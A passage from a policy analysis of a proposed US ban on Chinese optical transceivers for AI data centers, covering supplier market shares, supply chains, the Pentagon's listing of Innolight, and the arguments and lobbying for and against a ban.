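The most useful figure for AI clusters is probably LightCounting's, which gives Innolight and Eoptolink together more than 60% of the market for 800G and faster modules. By Cignal AI's revenue estimates, the two companies have only about 48% of data center optics at all speeds. Their lead therefore seems to be larger in faster modules, and a ban on new models would mainly affect those. Cignal AI's *Optical Component Revenue Reaches Nearly $25B in 2025* (2026) ranked Innolight first in shipments of 800G modules but found that Eoptolink, the American company Coherent and Nvidia were catching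 up.

Chinese companies are much weaker in long-distance modules. Links between separate data centers often use coherent optics (not to be confused with the company Coherent), which pack more data into each pulse by varying the light's phase as well as its strength. The leading suppliers of these modules are Marvell, Ciena, Nokia and Cisco's subsidiary Acacia. Cignal AI notes that all four make them outside China.

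The shares above are all worldwide, so they don't measure the Chinese share of what American data centers buy, which is what a US ban would affect. The Chinese suppliers' accounts give some idea of that share, because they show how much of their business depends on American customers.

### The main Chinese suppliers

**Innolight.** Liu Sheng, an engineer educated in the United States, founded Suzhou Innolight in 2008. The Wire China's *Company in the News Zhongji Innolight* (2026) reports that CapitalG, an investment fund of Google's parent company Alphabet, invested in the company in 2016, though Alphabet no longer has a stake. Zhongji Equipment, which began in 1987 as a maker of washing machine motors, later bought Innolight, and the group took the name Zhongji Innolight.

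Most Japanese and US suppliers had left the transceiver market by 2020, according to Lightwave's *LightCounting reports leadership shakeups in optical transceiver market* (2023), and Chinese companies picked up much of the business. LightCounting's *LightTrends Newsletter* put Innolight and Coherent level in 2022, before the AI boom, with transceiver sales of about $1.4 billion each, and suggested that Cisco and Huawei might lead the market by the end of the decade. By 2025, Innolight's revenue had almost quadrupled.

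American customers account for most of that growth. Innolight earned 61.7% of its revenue, roughly 12 billion yuan, in the United States in the first quarter of 2026, and Cignal AI estimates that US hyperscalers provide over 60% of its business. Innolight's five biggest customers bring in 75% of its revenue, according to The Wire China.

Sales outside mainland China made up 94.8% of the total in the first half of 2026, up from 86.4% a year earlier. One reason is that Chinese internet companies spend far less on data centers than American ones. According to Zhongji InnoLight, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested $164.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu invested 64.7 billion yuan (less than $10 billion) in the first quarter. These totals cover everything from land to chips, but transceiver orders tend to follow them.

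Counterpoint Research also cites US export controls on AI chips, which it believes limit Chinese operators to smaller clusters with 100G and 400G modules. This is somewhat overstated, since Innolight reports growing deliveries of 800G modules to customers in China. Still, Counterpoint estimates that leading Chinese makers get over 90% of their 800G and 1.6T revenue from buyers abroad, mainly US hyperscalers.

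Innolight is expanding quickly. It listed in Hong Kong on 30 July 2026, five days before Reuters reported the draft ban, and raised about $6.8 billion. Roughly 30% of the money is for factories that can make another 50 million high-end modules a year within three years, according to TrendForce (2026). TrendForce's *AI Optical Interconnect Boom Drives U.S. Firms to Expand Southeast Asia Outsourcing* (2026) projects worldwide shipments of a little over 92 million transceivers of all kinds in 2026, up from 26.5 million in 2023.

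The Pentagon had already added Innolight to its Section 1260H list in June 2026, according to Fierce Network's *Proposed U.S. ban on Chinese optical transceivers threatens AI data center boom*. This yearly list names companies the Pentagon identifies as Chinese military companies operating in the United States. It restricts what government contractors can buy, but private data centers can still use Innolight's modules.

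Eoptolink, the second-largest Chinese supplier, sells to Google, Microsoft and Amazon and had revenue of about $3.7 billion in 2025, according to a July 2026 profile in The Next Web. It depends on foreign buyers at least as much as Innolight does. Exports now bring in 96% of its revenue. That is up from 2024, when it earned 78% outside China, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *China's Hidden Point of Leverage* (2026).

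Researchers disagree about Eoptolink's rank. Counterpoint puts it third in the world in 2025, behind Coherent in second with about 17% of transceiver revenue. But Eoptolink's revenue of $3.7 billion would be about 19% of a $19 billion market, enough for second place if nearly all of it came from data center modules. Cignal AI ranked Eoptolink second in the first quarter of 2026, with $1.1 billion, less than half of Innolight's total.

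**HG Genuine.** HG Genuine sells directly to cloud companies, a strategy that LightCounting credits Innolight with starting. Cignal AI expects a ban to directly hit HG Genuine and the two market leaders, Innolight and Eoptolink, and estimates the three companies' combined market share at 51%. Subtracting the estimates for Innolight and Eoptolink leaves HG Genuine with about 3%, or some $200 million a quarter. A ban on only the two leaders would therefore cover almost as much of the current supply as a ban on all three.

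**Source Photonics and others.** Source Photonics has been among the ten largest suppliers for more than a decade, usually near the bottom. It manufactures in China and has a single-digit share, but Cignal AI lists it as only "possibly" exposed. Source Photonics and smaller companies make up the remaining roughly nine percentage points of the 60% share that Cignal AI attributes to Chinese suppliers. Two of the better-known smaller companies, Accelink and Hisense, each sold more than $600 million of transceivers in 2022. LightCounting counts seven Chinese companies among the ten largest module makers, and the Foundation for American Innovation counts eight. Most of them are much smaller than Innolight.

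### Factories in Southeast Asia

A module from a Chinese company may not be made in China. Zhongji InnoLight lists production bases in the mainland cities of Suzhou, Tongling and Chengdu, and in Taiwan and Thailand. It says the Chengdu business mainly serves customers in China. Eoptolink also produces at high volume in Thailand, and Cignal AI reports that InnoLight and other Chinese suppliers are rapidly adding capacity in Thailand and Indonesia. At least one smaller Chinese maker produces fast modules in Penang, Malaysia.

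For American orders, final assembly, optical alignment and testing often take place at these plants in Southeast Asia, according to Counterpoint Research, which describes the move there as preparation for tariffs and other trade barriers. US companies are also giving more work to contractors in the region, partly for geopolitical reasons, according to TrendForce.

Innolight has also separated part of its foreign business under the name TeraHop, the brand it uses for sales outside China. A Singapore company, TeraHop Pte. Ltd., has taken money from outside investors, who can demand it back under certain conditions. Innolight valued their stakes at 5.1 billion yuan in June 2026, up from 0.9 billion six months earlier. It includes TeraHop's obligations in the group's accounts, so it still treats the company as part of the group.

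Market share estimates generally assign a module to the country where its maker has its headquarters, and none of them splits production by factory location. The share of modules made in China must be lower than 56% or 60%, but the published figures do not show how much lower. That share would matter if the FCC wrote a rule based on where a product is made.

### Who makes which part

Market shares also count a module's full price as the seller's, even when much of that price pays for foreign chips. Zhongji InnoLight says optical and electrical chips make up more than half of the material cost of a mainstream fast module. Passive optical parts, which guide or filter light without using power, make up another 10% to 20%. The rest includes circuit boards and metal housings.

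Innolight and Eoptolink both buy their signal-processing chips from Broadcom and Marvell. Counterpoint Research calls these two suppliers a duopoly, though a smaller American company, MaxLinear, also sells the chips. Innolight reports that for speeds of 200G and above, the suppliers of a module's other electrical chips are also mainly outside China.

Sources disagree about where the lasers in transceivers come from. Cignal AI reports that most high-end lasers are made outside China. An unnamed networking equipment vendor told Fierce Network that "most lasers come through China", and warned that a ban on components would therefore do far more damage than a ban on finished modules.

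For the fast modules in AI clusters, the evidence favors Cignal AI. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) identifies the American company Lumentum as the leading supplier of indium phosphide lasers, especially the type that combines a laser and modulator on one chip. Counterpoint reports that Innolight and Eoptolink buy lasers from Lumentum, Coherent and Japan's Mitsubishi Electric. They have kept buying during a shortage. In 2025, demand for Lumentum's lasers exceeded its production capacity by roughly 30%, and the company had to ration them. Chinese module makers would have little reason to accept rationed supply if they could get enough equivalent lasers at home.

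The vendor may have been counting lasers that come "through" China without originating there. A laser chip made in the United States or Japan can go to a Chinese factory for packaging or for installation in a module, and Coherent does some of its own manufacturing in China. The vendor was also speaking of lasers in general, including the cheaper ones in slower equipment, while Cignal AI's statement concerns the high end. Chinese chipmakers do produce large volumes of one important type, continuous-wave lasers, which supply a steady beam to a separate modulator. The two accounts are compatible if companies from outside China make most of the advanced laser chips and many of those chips pass through Chinese factories on their way to a data center.

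**Passive parts and materials.** China is stronger in the module's passive parts, such as lenses, filters and isolators, which stop reflected light from returning to the laser and disturbing it. Cignal AI says the industry relies heavily on China for packaging, passive components and substrates (the crystal wafers on which manufacturers build chips), in contrast to high-end lasers. An American laser may therefore depend on Chinese materials, which gives Beijing a possible means of retaliation.

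Chinese companies dominate **assembly and test**, which is difficult work. The maker must align lasers, lenses and fibers with extreme precision, remove the heat from a tightly packed case, and test every module, while producing millions of them with few rejects. Counterpoint compares Innolight's role to that of Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, and considers Innolight's skill at volume production a bigger advantage than cheap labor.

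Innolight's profits support that view. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 45.8% in the first half of 2026, which is high for a company that mostly assembles other firms' chips. Shortages have probably raised the margin by letting suppliers charge more, but it was already 38.7% a year earlier.

New competitors also have to win over buyers. According to Innolight, a customer certifies the supplier, inspects its factory and then approves each product separately. A hyperscaler that has done this for one supplier has a reason to keep ordering from that supplier.

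The large American optical companies have mostly concentrated on components, which Cignal AI describes as the highest-margin part of the business. Lumentum once left the module business and returned only by buying Cloud Light. Nvidia relies heavily on Fabrinet, a contract manufacturer, to build its modules. The vendor who spoke to Fierce Network said that nobody in the United States was making transceivers "at any volume".

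## The case for a ban

Supporters of a ban worry that Beijing could use transceivers to steal data, plant malware or disrupt service. They also worry that Beijing could stop selling transceivers, leaving new AI chips idle for lack of a small part. These security and dependence risks are separate, so removing one would not remove the other.

### Spying and sabotage

Reuters attributes the security worry to the Trump administration, though AsiaOne's version of its report gives no example of a tampered module. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) gave the general reasoning in its August comments to the FCC, arguing that Beijing has become more aggressive over the past five years in targeting American hospital networks, utilities and telecom companies. FDD thinks Beijing wants to collect intelligence and possibly to plant weaknesses it could exploit in a crisis with the United States.

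FDD was writing about Chinese equipment in general, but it has applied similar reasoning to hardware that serves data centers. In a supportive statement that the FCC released with its July listings, FDD warned that foreign-made inverters, which sit farther from the data than transceivers do, could create hidden vulnerabilities in the power systems behind the grid and factories.

Supporters of a ban argue that the government should act without waiting for evidence that Innolight or Eoptolink has done anything wrong. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to assist state intelligence work, so even an honest supplier could receive an order it cannot refuse. Each module runs firmware that its maker wrote, and a large AI site may contain hundreds of thousands of modules.

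The argument depends on what a module can physically do, which is disputed. Two networking equipment vendors told Fierce Network they were unsure why the government wanted a ban, and the outlet notes that extracting data through a transceiver isn't easy. Both vendors guessed that officials were trying to eliminate a chokepoint, which is the argument about dependence on Chinese suppliers.

A US ban would also not apply to many data centers. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, points out that most data center construction is happening overseas, where US regulators have no jurisdiction. American companies could keep installing new Chinese modules there.

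### A small part that can idle the rest

In May 2026, more than two months before Reuters reported the draft, the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argued that dependence on Chinese transceivers gives China a hidden point of leverage. It says a single cluster of Nvidia's GB200 chips needs nearly 18,500 modules. That would be consistent with about 4,600 accelerators using four modules each, a small cluster by current standards. The think tank adds that a cutoff would also affect energy providers, telecom companies and ordinary corporate networks, which rely on the same suppliers.

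The modules are cheap compared with what they connect. TrendForce forecasts worldwide AI transceiver sales of $26 billion in 2026. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google alone would invest about 25 times that much in a year at their second-quarter pace. Counterpoint Research says transceivers have changed from commodity telecom parts into "mission-critical bottlenecks" for AI clusters. Sameh Boujelbene of the research firm Dell'Oro Group told Fierce Network that transceivers are among the largest positions China still holds in the AI hardware supply chain.

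If Beijing stopped transceiver exports, modules already in use would keep working. Operators could run existing clusters until their spare parts ran out, but they would struggle to connect new ones. A cutoff would therefore mainly threaten the growth of American computing capacity, and Beijing could choose when to impose it.

China has used this kind of power before. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Chained to China* (2025) describes how Beijing suspended rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, after Chinese and Japanese ships collided near islands that both countries claim. Rare earths are metals used in magnets and electronics, and China refines most of them. The commission, which advises Congress, argues that China deepened the world's dependence on its refineries over the following years.

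More recently, the administration shelved the Commerce Department's curbs on Chinese data center equipment. According to Lawfare, officials wanted to avoid antagonizing Beijing after a confrontation over rare earths a few months earlier. If so, China's control of rare earths had already helped protect its sales of other products, and supporters of a ban can reasonably argue that the problem gets worse the longer Washington waits.

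Still, these precedents involve raw materials, and China has less leverage with transceivers. Innolight and Eoptolink earn most of their revenue abroad, so an export ban would badly damage two of China's most successful technology companies. Their fast modules also contain American chips. China could accept that damage in a serious crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, but it has little reason to do so in an ordinary trade dispute.

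It is also less obvious how a ban would end dependence, since it removes suppliers without adding any. Supporters have to assume that it would push buyers and investors toward other manufacturers. This assumption has some logic, because a hyperscaler that pays more for a non-Chinese module bears the whole extra cost, while its competitors share the benefit of a more secure supply. A rule that applies to everyone removes that disadvantage. But a later Foundation for American Innovation report, cited by AsiaOne, concludes that the American companies Coherent and Lumentum lack the scale to replace the Chinese vendors. That finding shows both that the dependence is serious and that a sudden ban would do serious harm.

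### The comparison with Huawei

The argument for acting now draws on the American experience with Huawei. Many small, mostly rural carriers had built their networks with cheap equipment from Huawei and ZTE before the government decided it was unsafe. In 2021 the FCC launched a program known as "rip and replace" to reimburse carriers for removing it. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion, but the approved costs came to almost $5 billion, and Congress didn't authorize the rest until December 2024.

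Supporters of restrictions want to avoid paying to install Chinese equipment and then paying again to remove it. Lawmakers made this case for a related product in the summer of 2026, when they introduced the FIREWALL Act. The bipartisan bill would stop recipients of federal broadband money from spending it on fiber-optic cable from countries of concern, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Bill Seeks to Avoid Another ‘Rip-and-Replace’ with Foreign Fiber Ban* (2026).

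The previous October, the chairmen of two House committees had told the Commerce Department that, as a general principle, the United States needed a secure technology ecosystem "from the very beginning of each supply chain", or adversaries would keep exploiting its dependence (Moolenaar and Mast, 2025). They asked for a briefing within a month on when the department would assess the sectors they had named.

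Data centers seem to offer a good opportunity to act early because many haven't been built yet. Microsoft has 35 under construction in the United States and another 134 planned, according to figures from the market intelligence firm Cleanview, reported by AsiaOne. A rule that took effect before Microsoft ordered networking equipment for the 134 planned sites could keep a lot of Chinese hardware out of them.

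The comparison with Huawei equipment is imperfect, however, because transceivers are much easier to remove and operators replace them anyway as speeds rise. A technician can unplug a transceiver in seconds, whereas replacing a Huawei base station may require a crew, a tower climb and new software elsewhere in the network. Most of the cost of removing transceivers later would be for new modules, and the main difficulty would be finding enough replacements.

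The other difference is market share. Huawei never supplied the largest American carriers on a similar scale, and Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung were ready to sell replacements. Chinese transceiver makers already supply the biggest American buyers, so a ban would come after the industry had grown dependent on them.

A ban on new models could also disrupt products that data centers are already buying, because manufacturers will keep revising them. Cignal AI's *FCC Ban on New Chinese Optical Modules* (2026) points out that 1.6T modules are at an early stage and will go through many revisions, and that manufacturers are planning another round of cost reductions for 800G. Cignal AI is certain that the revised modules would count as new. Chinese factories could still ship the versions that already had approval, so some of the planned sites would fill up with Chinese modules anyway.

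The timing argument is strongest for 3.2T modules, because hardly anyone has installed them yet. But a data center that opens in 2027 will have to use an earlier generation.

### How Innolight came to be on the Pentagon's list

The campaign against Innolight began well before the FCC's draft. In 2024, the House Select Committee on China identified the company as the world's leading provider of optical modules. On 7 October 2025, Deputy Secretary of War Stephen Feinberg wrote to the congressional defense committees recommending eight Chinese companies for the Section 1260H list. The eight included Innolight and Eoptolink, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, though news coverage focused on better-known companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and BYD.

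The list is named after a section of a defense law for fiscal year 2021. Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H "Chinese Military Companies" List* (2026) explains that the law requires the Pentagon to publish the list every year until the end of 2030. A company can qualify by belonging to the Chinese military or by contributing to China's defense industry through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the armed forces.

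In December 2025, members of Congress welcomed Feinberg's letter and proposed more additions in fields such as biotechnology, robotics and semiconductors (Moolenaar, Scott and colleagues, 2025). The Pentagon posted a new list in February 2026 but withdrew it the same day without explanation, according to California Insider's *US Flags Alibaba, Baidu, BYD for Allegedly Aiding Chinese Military*.

A very similar list followed on 8 June. WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) includes Innolight among the additions, and TechInsights' *Compliance Monitor Commentary* (2026) puts the new total at 188 entities. AsiaOne and Fierce Network describe Innolight as listed but do not say the same of Eoptolink, so the Pentagon seems to have added only one of the two transceiver makers Feinberg recommended.

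The listing has limited direct effects:

- Since 30 June 2026, the Pentagon has been unable to award contracts directly to listed companies.
- From June 2027, restrictions will also apply to purchases through third-party suppliers, according to B2B News' *Pentagon expands list of Chinese firms with alleged military ties* (2026). The Wire China reports that American companies will be unable to use Innolight's components in products for the military.
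- Private companies can still buy Innolight's modules and invest in it. Its Hong Kong share sale went ahead seven weeks after the Pentagon named it.

The indirect effects may matter more. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies' *Updated Pentagon List Targets China’s Military-Civil Fusion Program* (2026) quotes John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee, calling the June designations a warning to American businesses as well as to government. The Foundation for American Innovation describes being on the Pentagon's list as the usual first step toward a ban on government purchases, and sometimes on purchases by the public.

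In August, after Reuters reported the draft, the committee used the listing to argue for a ban. It posted that a Chinese military company such as Innolight "should not be wiring" America's data centers, and urged the FCC to "move forward" and keep new Chinese-linked transceivers out of American networks.

Innolight disputed the designation, Electronics360 reports. Listed companies can appeal to the Pentagon, and some have gone to court. In 2021, under an older law, a federal judge overturned the phone maker Xiaomi's designation because the government had not adequately shown that the Chinese military owned, controlled or was affiliated with the company. The drone maker DJI lost its case in September 2025, when another judge found enough evidence that it contributed to China's defense industry. A listing can therefore be wrong, but under the current law the government can defend one without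 proving military control.

Even if the listing is correct, it is weak evidence for the security argument. It concerns the company's relationship with the Chinese military, and a company can help that military without tampering with what it sells to Google. The FCC also does not seem to treat the listing as the national security determination it needs. The agency says it must act when it receives such a determination, but Innolight was still not on the Covered List in September, three months after the Pentagon named it.

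### Would a ban slow American AI?

Microsoft and other companies have told the administration that a ban would slow data center construction and could permanently damage America's lead over China in AI. John Miller of the lobbying group ITI told Reuters that many cloud companies have already bought their AI chips, which could sit unused without transceivers to connect them.

Supporters can respond that if losing Chinese modules would leave American chips idle, Beijing already has the power to idle them, and every new data center that relies on those modules increases that power. On this reasoning, the United States should accept a manageable delay now to avoid a worse one during a crisis.

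That reply is a good answer to anyone who denies that the dependence is dangerous. It is a weaker case for an immediate ban, because a ban would certainly reduce supply, while China might never cut it off. The reply supports an immediate ban only if Washington can make the transition less painful than an embargo would be.

In its August comments, FDD acknowledged that a ban on Chinese components would impose both initial and continuing costs. It suggested phasing in the restrictions, either by giving companies more time to comply or by starting with components in critical infrastructure, so that buyers could switch to suppliers in allied countries. But it wants the FCC to presume that products made or designed in China should not receive exemptions.

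Officials are reportedly considering a 3.2T threshold, which AsiaOne notes could also give American optical companies time to expand production before the ban had much effect.

Some supporters of the FCC's earlier listings add that restrictions create demand for domestic products. One statement in the FCC's July collection called the action on drones "a shot in the arm" for American manufacturers. A transceiver ban could likewise bring Coherent and Lumentum more orders, but building factories and training workers to fill them would take time.

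An industry analyst who spoke anonymously to Fierce Network recommended combining a ban with incentives to manufacture in the United States. The analyst's model was the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidized American factories for companies such as the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. One vendor preferred the example of a $42.5 billion federal broadband program, which requires recipients to buy certain American-made equipment. The vendor said the program succeeded because officials first asked manufacturers what they could realistically build, and because manufacturers were assured that customers would pay more for it. The FCC cannot offer factory subsidies through a Covered List entry, so Congress or another department would have to provide them.

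## The case against a ban

Opponents argue that a ban would hurt the industry it is meant to protect, because expensive AI chips could sit unused for lack of transceivers and the US lead over China could shrink. Most of these opponents have money at stake, and many have made the argument privately or anonymously.

### The lobbying from May to November

Trade groups were fighting the expansion of the Covered List before anyone reported a plan to ban transceivers. In May 2026, several of them, including the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobbying group for technology companies, objected in a letter to the FCC chairman that the government was treating American companies as security risks merely because their products were made abroad (CCIA, *Multi Association Letter to Chairman Carr on Covered List Expansion*, 2026).

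POLITICO reported on the transceiver plan within a day of the first Reuters report. The short version on its energy news site, *Trump’s China crackdown could target AI data center gear* (Hendel and Desrochers, 2026), cited three anonymous industry officials who knew about the internal deliberations. The officials said the administration might put transceivers on its list of risky foreign companies and equipment, and they were anxious about the scope of a ban. This partly corroborates the Reuters story, though the two outlets may have shared sources. It also suggests that officials plan to add transceivers to the Covered List rather than propose a rule for the FCC's commissioners to vote on.

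Hendel and Desrochers do not say what worried the officials about the scope. Other companies and advisers wanted to know whether a ban would cover the parts inside a module. Schuman points out that many suppliers outside China use some Chinese components. A ban on components could therefore force buyers to investigate their suppliers' suppliers.

On 13 August the lobbying group ITI sent a letter to the FCC asking it to "refrain from adding optical transceivers" to the list. ITI stressed that supply disruptions could harm data center construction and American leadership in AI. The letter's publicly known contents come from a Reuters report, which AsiaOne reprinted in November. The quoted passages do not dispute that Chinese modules could be a security risk.

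Within weeks of the first Reuters report, Microsoft and a handful of other firms took their concerns to the White House's National Security Council and Office of Science and Technology Policy. Two people familiar with the situation told Reuters that the companies described the supply problems a ban would cause. Approaching the National Security Council made sense because its committees can produce the security finding used to justify a listing.

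In September, two networking equipment makers spoke anonymously to Fierce Network. One predicted that a ban would virtually halt US data center construction.

The same month, two trade associations filed comments on the proposals in FCC 26-50, which also contains the July order on components. INCOMPAS (2026), which represents telecom companies and builders of AI infrastructure, warned that delays in obtaining equipment slow construction. It also objected that broad rules could make companies liable for information about their suppliers that they cannot verify. CCIA (2026) asked the FCC to target identifiable threats instead of restricting products simply because they come from abroad.

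Neither association's announcement mentions transceivers, and neither position rules out the ban Reuters described. CCIA wants restrictions to focus on foreign adversaries, which a ban on Chinese modules would do. INCOMPAS wants the FCC to follow the findings of national security bodies, and a proper finding on transceivers would meet that condition. The filings show the industry dislikes broad rules, but they are weak evidence that it opposes this ban.

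CCIA (2026) also estimated that the FCC's 2026 Covered List actions would cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the agency adopts its latest proposals. The group contrasted this with the FCC's estimate of $489 million. The narrower scope of the FCC's estimate weakens the comparison, since it covers only the rules adopted on 22 July and was published five days before the inverter and robot listings. Neither estimate includes the cost of a transceiver ban.

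In the November report that made the White House meetings public, ITI's John Miller said a ban could arguably bring data center construction to a halt.

### Who spoke on the record

Miller is the only industry lobbyist these reports quote by name against a transceiver ban. Reuters identified Microsoft as one of the companies at the White House meetings, but Microsoft declined to comment, and the other companies remain unnamed. According to Fierce Network, equipment vendors have been silent in public. The other named critics are mostly analysts and consultants.

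The companies have not explained their silence. They may not want to defend a supplier that the Pentagon calls a Chinese military company, or to publicly oppose an administration whose goodwill they need on other matters. They can object through a trade association without doing either.

The equipment makers' anonymity makes their claims harder to assess. They have an incentive to exaggerate the damage from a ban, and their reputations won't suffer if their predictions are wrong. But they order modules and know how long deliveries take, which outsiders can only estimate.

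### Why chips could stand idle

The main argument against a ban, made by Miller, is that cloud companies would have to wait for modules before they could connect chips they have already bought. A chip cannot be used in a shared training job without a network connection.

Counterpoint Research made the same argument on the day of the first Reuters report. It warned that one missing batch of transceivers can idle a billion dollars' worth of AI chips, and that restricting imports could delay new 800G and 1.6T clusters by several quarters. Nader Henein of the research firm Gartner told Schuman that losing a supplier would limit how much the industry could build, because the remaining suppliers have no spare capacity.

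Delay is expensive because AI chips lose value quickly. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips and expects to use them for five years. The chips lose an average of $50 million in value each quarter, whether or not they are running. A three-quarter delay would waste $150 million, before counting the revenue the chips could have earned.

A shortage would do much more harm than a price increase. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invest about 25 times as much as the whole world spends on AI transceivers, so even if the price of every module doubled, their total costs would rise by 4% at most. They would almost certainly pay that to get their chips running, but paying more doesn't help if there aren't enough modules to buy.

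The last step in the argument is that a ban would shrink the American lead over China, because it would slow American data centers without slowing Chinese ones. One vendor told Fierce Network that slowing down the hyperscalers and AI companies such as OpenAI "would be a disaster for us". A ban might even help Chinese buyers a little, since Innolight and Eoptolink would have more modules to sell in China. But the extra modules would not make much difference if US export controls on AI chips limit Chinese clusters, as Counterpoint Research believes.

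Microsoft and its allies told the administration that the damage could be irreparable. This claim is harder to defend, because a shortage would ease as other suppliers expanded. The damage would be permanent only if the lost time mattered a great deal, which it might if a small lead in AI helps a country build a larger one. The companies do not address this possibility in their reported arguments.

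### How much depends on the type of ban

Reuters has described a ban on new models, under which Chinese companies could keep shipping the approved 800G and 1.6T modules that most chips bought in 2026 would use. The argument that a ban would leave chips idle is strongest against a ban that cuts off all Chinese modules at once. Large numbers of chips would stand idle only if the ban went beyond new models, or if approved models became hard to keep making.

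The FCC could later stop imports of approved models, and Cignal AI expects revised versions to count as new models. But a ban on only modules of 3.2T and above would hardly affect chips that companies have already bought, because those modules are not due to enter volume production until 2028.

Hyperscalers plan their networks years ahead, so even a ban limited to new models could disrupt designs they are already working on. Cignal AI expects Innolight to be a leading maker of 3.2T modules, and notes that Innolight has said it is taking part in a Google project to develop a 2.4T module. Such future products may be part of the reason Microsoft lobbied the White House over the ban. Weeks earlier, in August, Aman Mahapatra of the consulting firm Tribeca Softtech had predicted, wrongly in Microsoft's case, that exempting existing models would be "generous enough to mute the hyperscaler objection",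 Schuman reports.

### Would construction stop or slow down?

Of the two vendors who spoke to Fierce Network, one said that "virtually nothing" would get built. The other expected a supply shortage that would either slow construction or make transceivers more expensive.

The first vendor's reason was that nobody makes transceivers in large numbers in the United States. That would explain a near-total halt if the ban covered every foreign-made module, one possibility the vendors were considering, but not if it covered only Chinese modules. Non-Chinese companies collect about 40% of the world's revenue from data center transceivers, and American buyers could outbid others for their output.

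Analysts without a product to sell in this market mostly predict a slowdown. Sameh Boujelbene of Dell'Oro Group expects "meaningful near-term supply chain challenges". Cignal AI says prices and delivery times would rise and construction would slow. A slowdown is more plausible than a halt, though its length depends on how fast other suppliers can expand. The vendors thought even a rushed American factory would take two to three years.

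The timing makes the problem worse because few factories now have idle production lines to take the orders a ban would redirect. Boujelbene's colleague Jimmy Yu called it "a terrible time" to restrict data center components, according to Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be ‘terrible,’ analysts say*. Yu specializes in networks outside data centers and described the transceiver shortage as his understanding, but Cignal AI, which tracks these modules directly, agrees that supply is already tight.

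Some critics also doubt that the country would get much security in return for the delay. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, told Schuman that banning Huawei and ZTE had not made Canada any safer, though he gave no evidence, and it would be hard to measure attacks that a ban had prevented. Cignal AI sees no genuine security risk in transceivers. It asked why the Trump administration would want to ban them now after exempting them from its 2025 tariffs, and in August it did not expect a ban to last. But the exemption shows only that officials wanted to keep the modules affordable at the time, not that they had looked into the security risk.

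### Who would lose, and who might gain

Hyperscalers mostly want reliable supply. They buy most of their modules from Chinese companies, so they have the most to lose in absolute terms, but they are also better protected than other buyers. Irina Tsukerman, a geopolitical analyst, told Schuman that they can negotiate directly with manufacturers, sign long-term contracts and approve several suppliers for the same part.

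Equipment vendors worry more about cost, especially if the rules push them to manufacture in the United States. They would have to build factories and train workers, since much of the skilled labor is in Southeast Asia. They would also need suppliers nearby, but the current supply chain is organized around factories in Malaysia and China. The first vendor told Fierce Network that customers expect to pay 5–7% extra for American-made equipment, while manufacturers expect the premium to be closer to 25%. The second vendor feared that companies forced to move production would price themselves out of the market.

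This objection applies mainly to rules that require American production. A ban limited to Chinese companies would let vendors keep buying from non-Chinese suppliers in Southeast Asia, although prices would still rise.

**Smaller buyers** could suffer even if hyperscalers got all the modules they needed. Broadband and wireless companies, regional data centers and ordinary businesses with their own AI clusters have much less buying power. Tsukerman said many of them rely on distributors that sell cheaper Chinese products. Mahapatra predicted that such businesses would compete with Microsoft and Meta for the same scarce supply and lose.

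The current memory chip shortage is a recent example. Amazon raised its forecast for 2026 capital spending by $20 billion because of memory prices, Fierce Network reports. Few regional telecom companies could increase their spending that way, and the first vendor said that weaker buyers had already lost out on memory. Transceivers might be less of a problem for some of them, because telecom companies use many long-distance modules, whose leading makers are outside China, and many smaller networks can keep using older, slower models that already have approval. But demand from hyperscalers could still leave them short if factories switched production to faster modules.

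American module makers are the most obvious winners from a ban. Shares in Lumentum rose 7% on news of the proposal, Coherent 11% and Applied Optoelectronics 18%, according to Reuters' *Trump administration drafting ban on Chinese data center devices, sources say* (2026). Applied Optoelectronics' larger gain makes sense because it is the smallest of the three in data center optics, so a few extra orders would greatly increase its sales. Cignal AI estimates that it sold $81 million of data center optics in the first quarter of 2026. It could double that by taking over about 3% of Innolight's sales.

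Counterpoint Research also expects American module makers to win orders and charge higher prices in the long term, but Cignal AI thinks nobody would benefit in the short term. It believes Lumentum, Coherent and Broadcom would rather sell components than make modules. Some of those components go to Innolight and Eoptolink, so the American companies could lose some customers under a ban.

Cignal AI sees a better opportunity for contract manufacturers such as Fabrinet, Sanmina and Jabil, which build products for other companies. But they would first have to invest heavily and trust that Washington won't reverse the policy six months later. The share prices are consistent with Cignal AI's forecast if investors were looking further ahead, or if they expected a shortage to raise the price of the products the American companies could already make.

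### Buying before a ban

Some buyers may not wait for the FCC to decide. Schuman reports that Mahapatra advised businesses to act before the government publishes a restriction and secure transceivers for everything they plan to build through 2028. Mahapatra expected panic buying to use up non-Chinese suppliers' capacity between the announcement of a ban and its start, so that later buyers would have to wait for modules no matter how much they offered to pay.

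The consultants Schuman interviewed disagreed about the security risk, which affects whether it is wise to stockpile Chinese modules. Tsukerman takes the danger seriously because modern modules contain firmware, memory and management functions. She worries about corrupted updates and about interference during a political crisis. Mahapatra calls a transceiver "a comparatively dumb device" and considers the risk of spying through current Chinese models small. He thinks security departments should spend their money protecting software and user accounts instead.

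A buyer who agrees with Tsukerman can still follow part of Mahapatra's advice by reserving future production from suppliers outside China. If the ban covers only new models, this is more useful than stockpiling Chinese modules, since approved ones would remain available at first. A stockpile would protect against a later ban on approved models, but the FCC would probably have to give notice of that, so buyers would have some time to react.

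Stockpiling has other limits. Companies cannot stockpile 3.2T modules because factories do not make them yet. A company that buys 800G modules for a data center opening in 2028 may find that its new switches need faster ones. And if many companies buy early, they create some of the shortage they are trying to avoid. Smaller buyers are again at a disadvantage because they have less cash to tie up in spare parts.

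Early buying would partly defeat the purpose of a ban. The industry already knows about the draft, so American companies can order more Chinese modules for as long as officials are working on it. It would be difficult to tell how much early buying is happening, because Innolight's sales were already growing rapidly before August.

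## The case for a narrower measure

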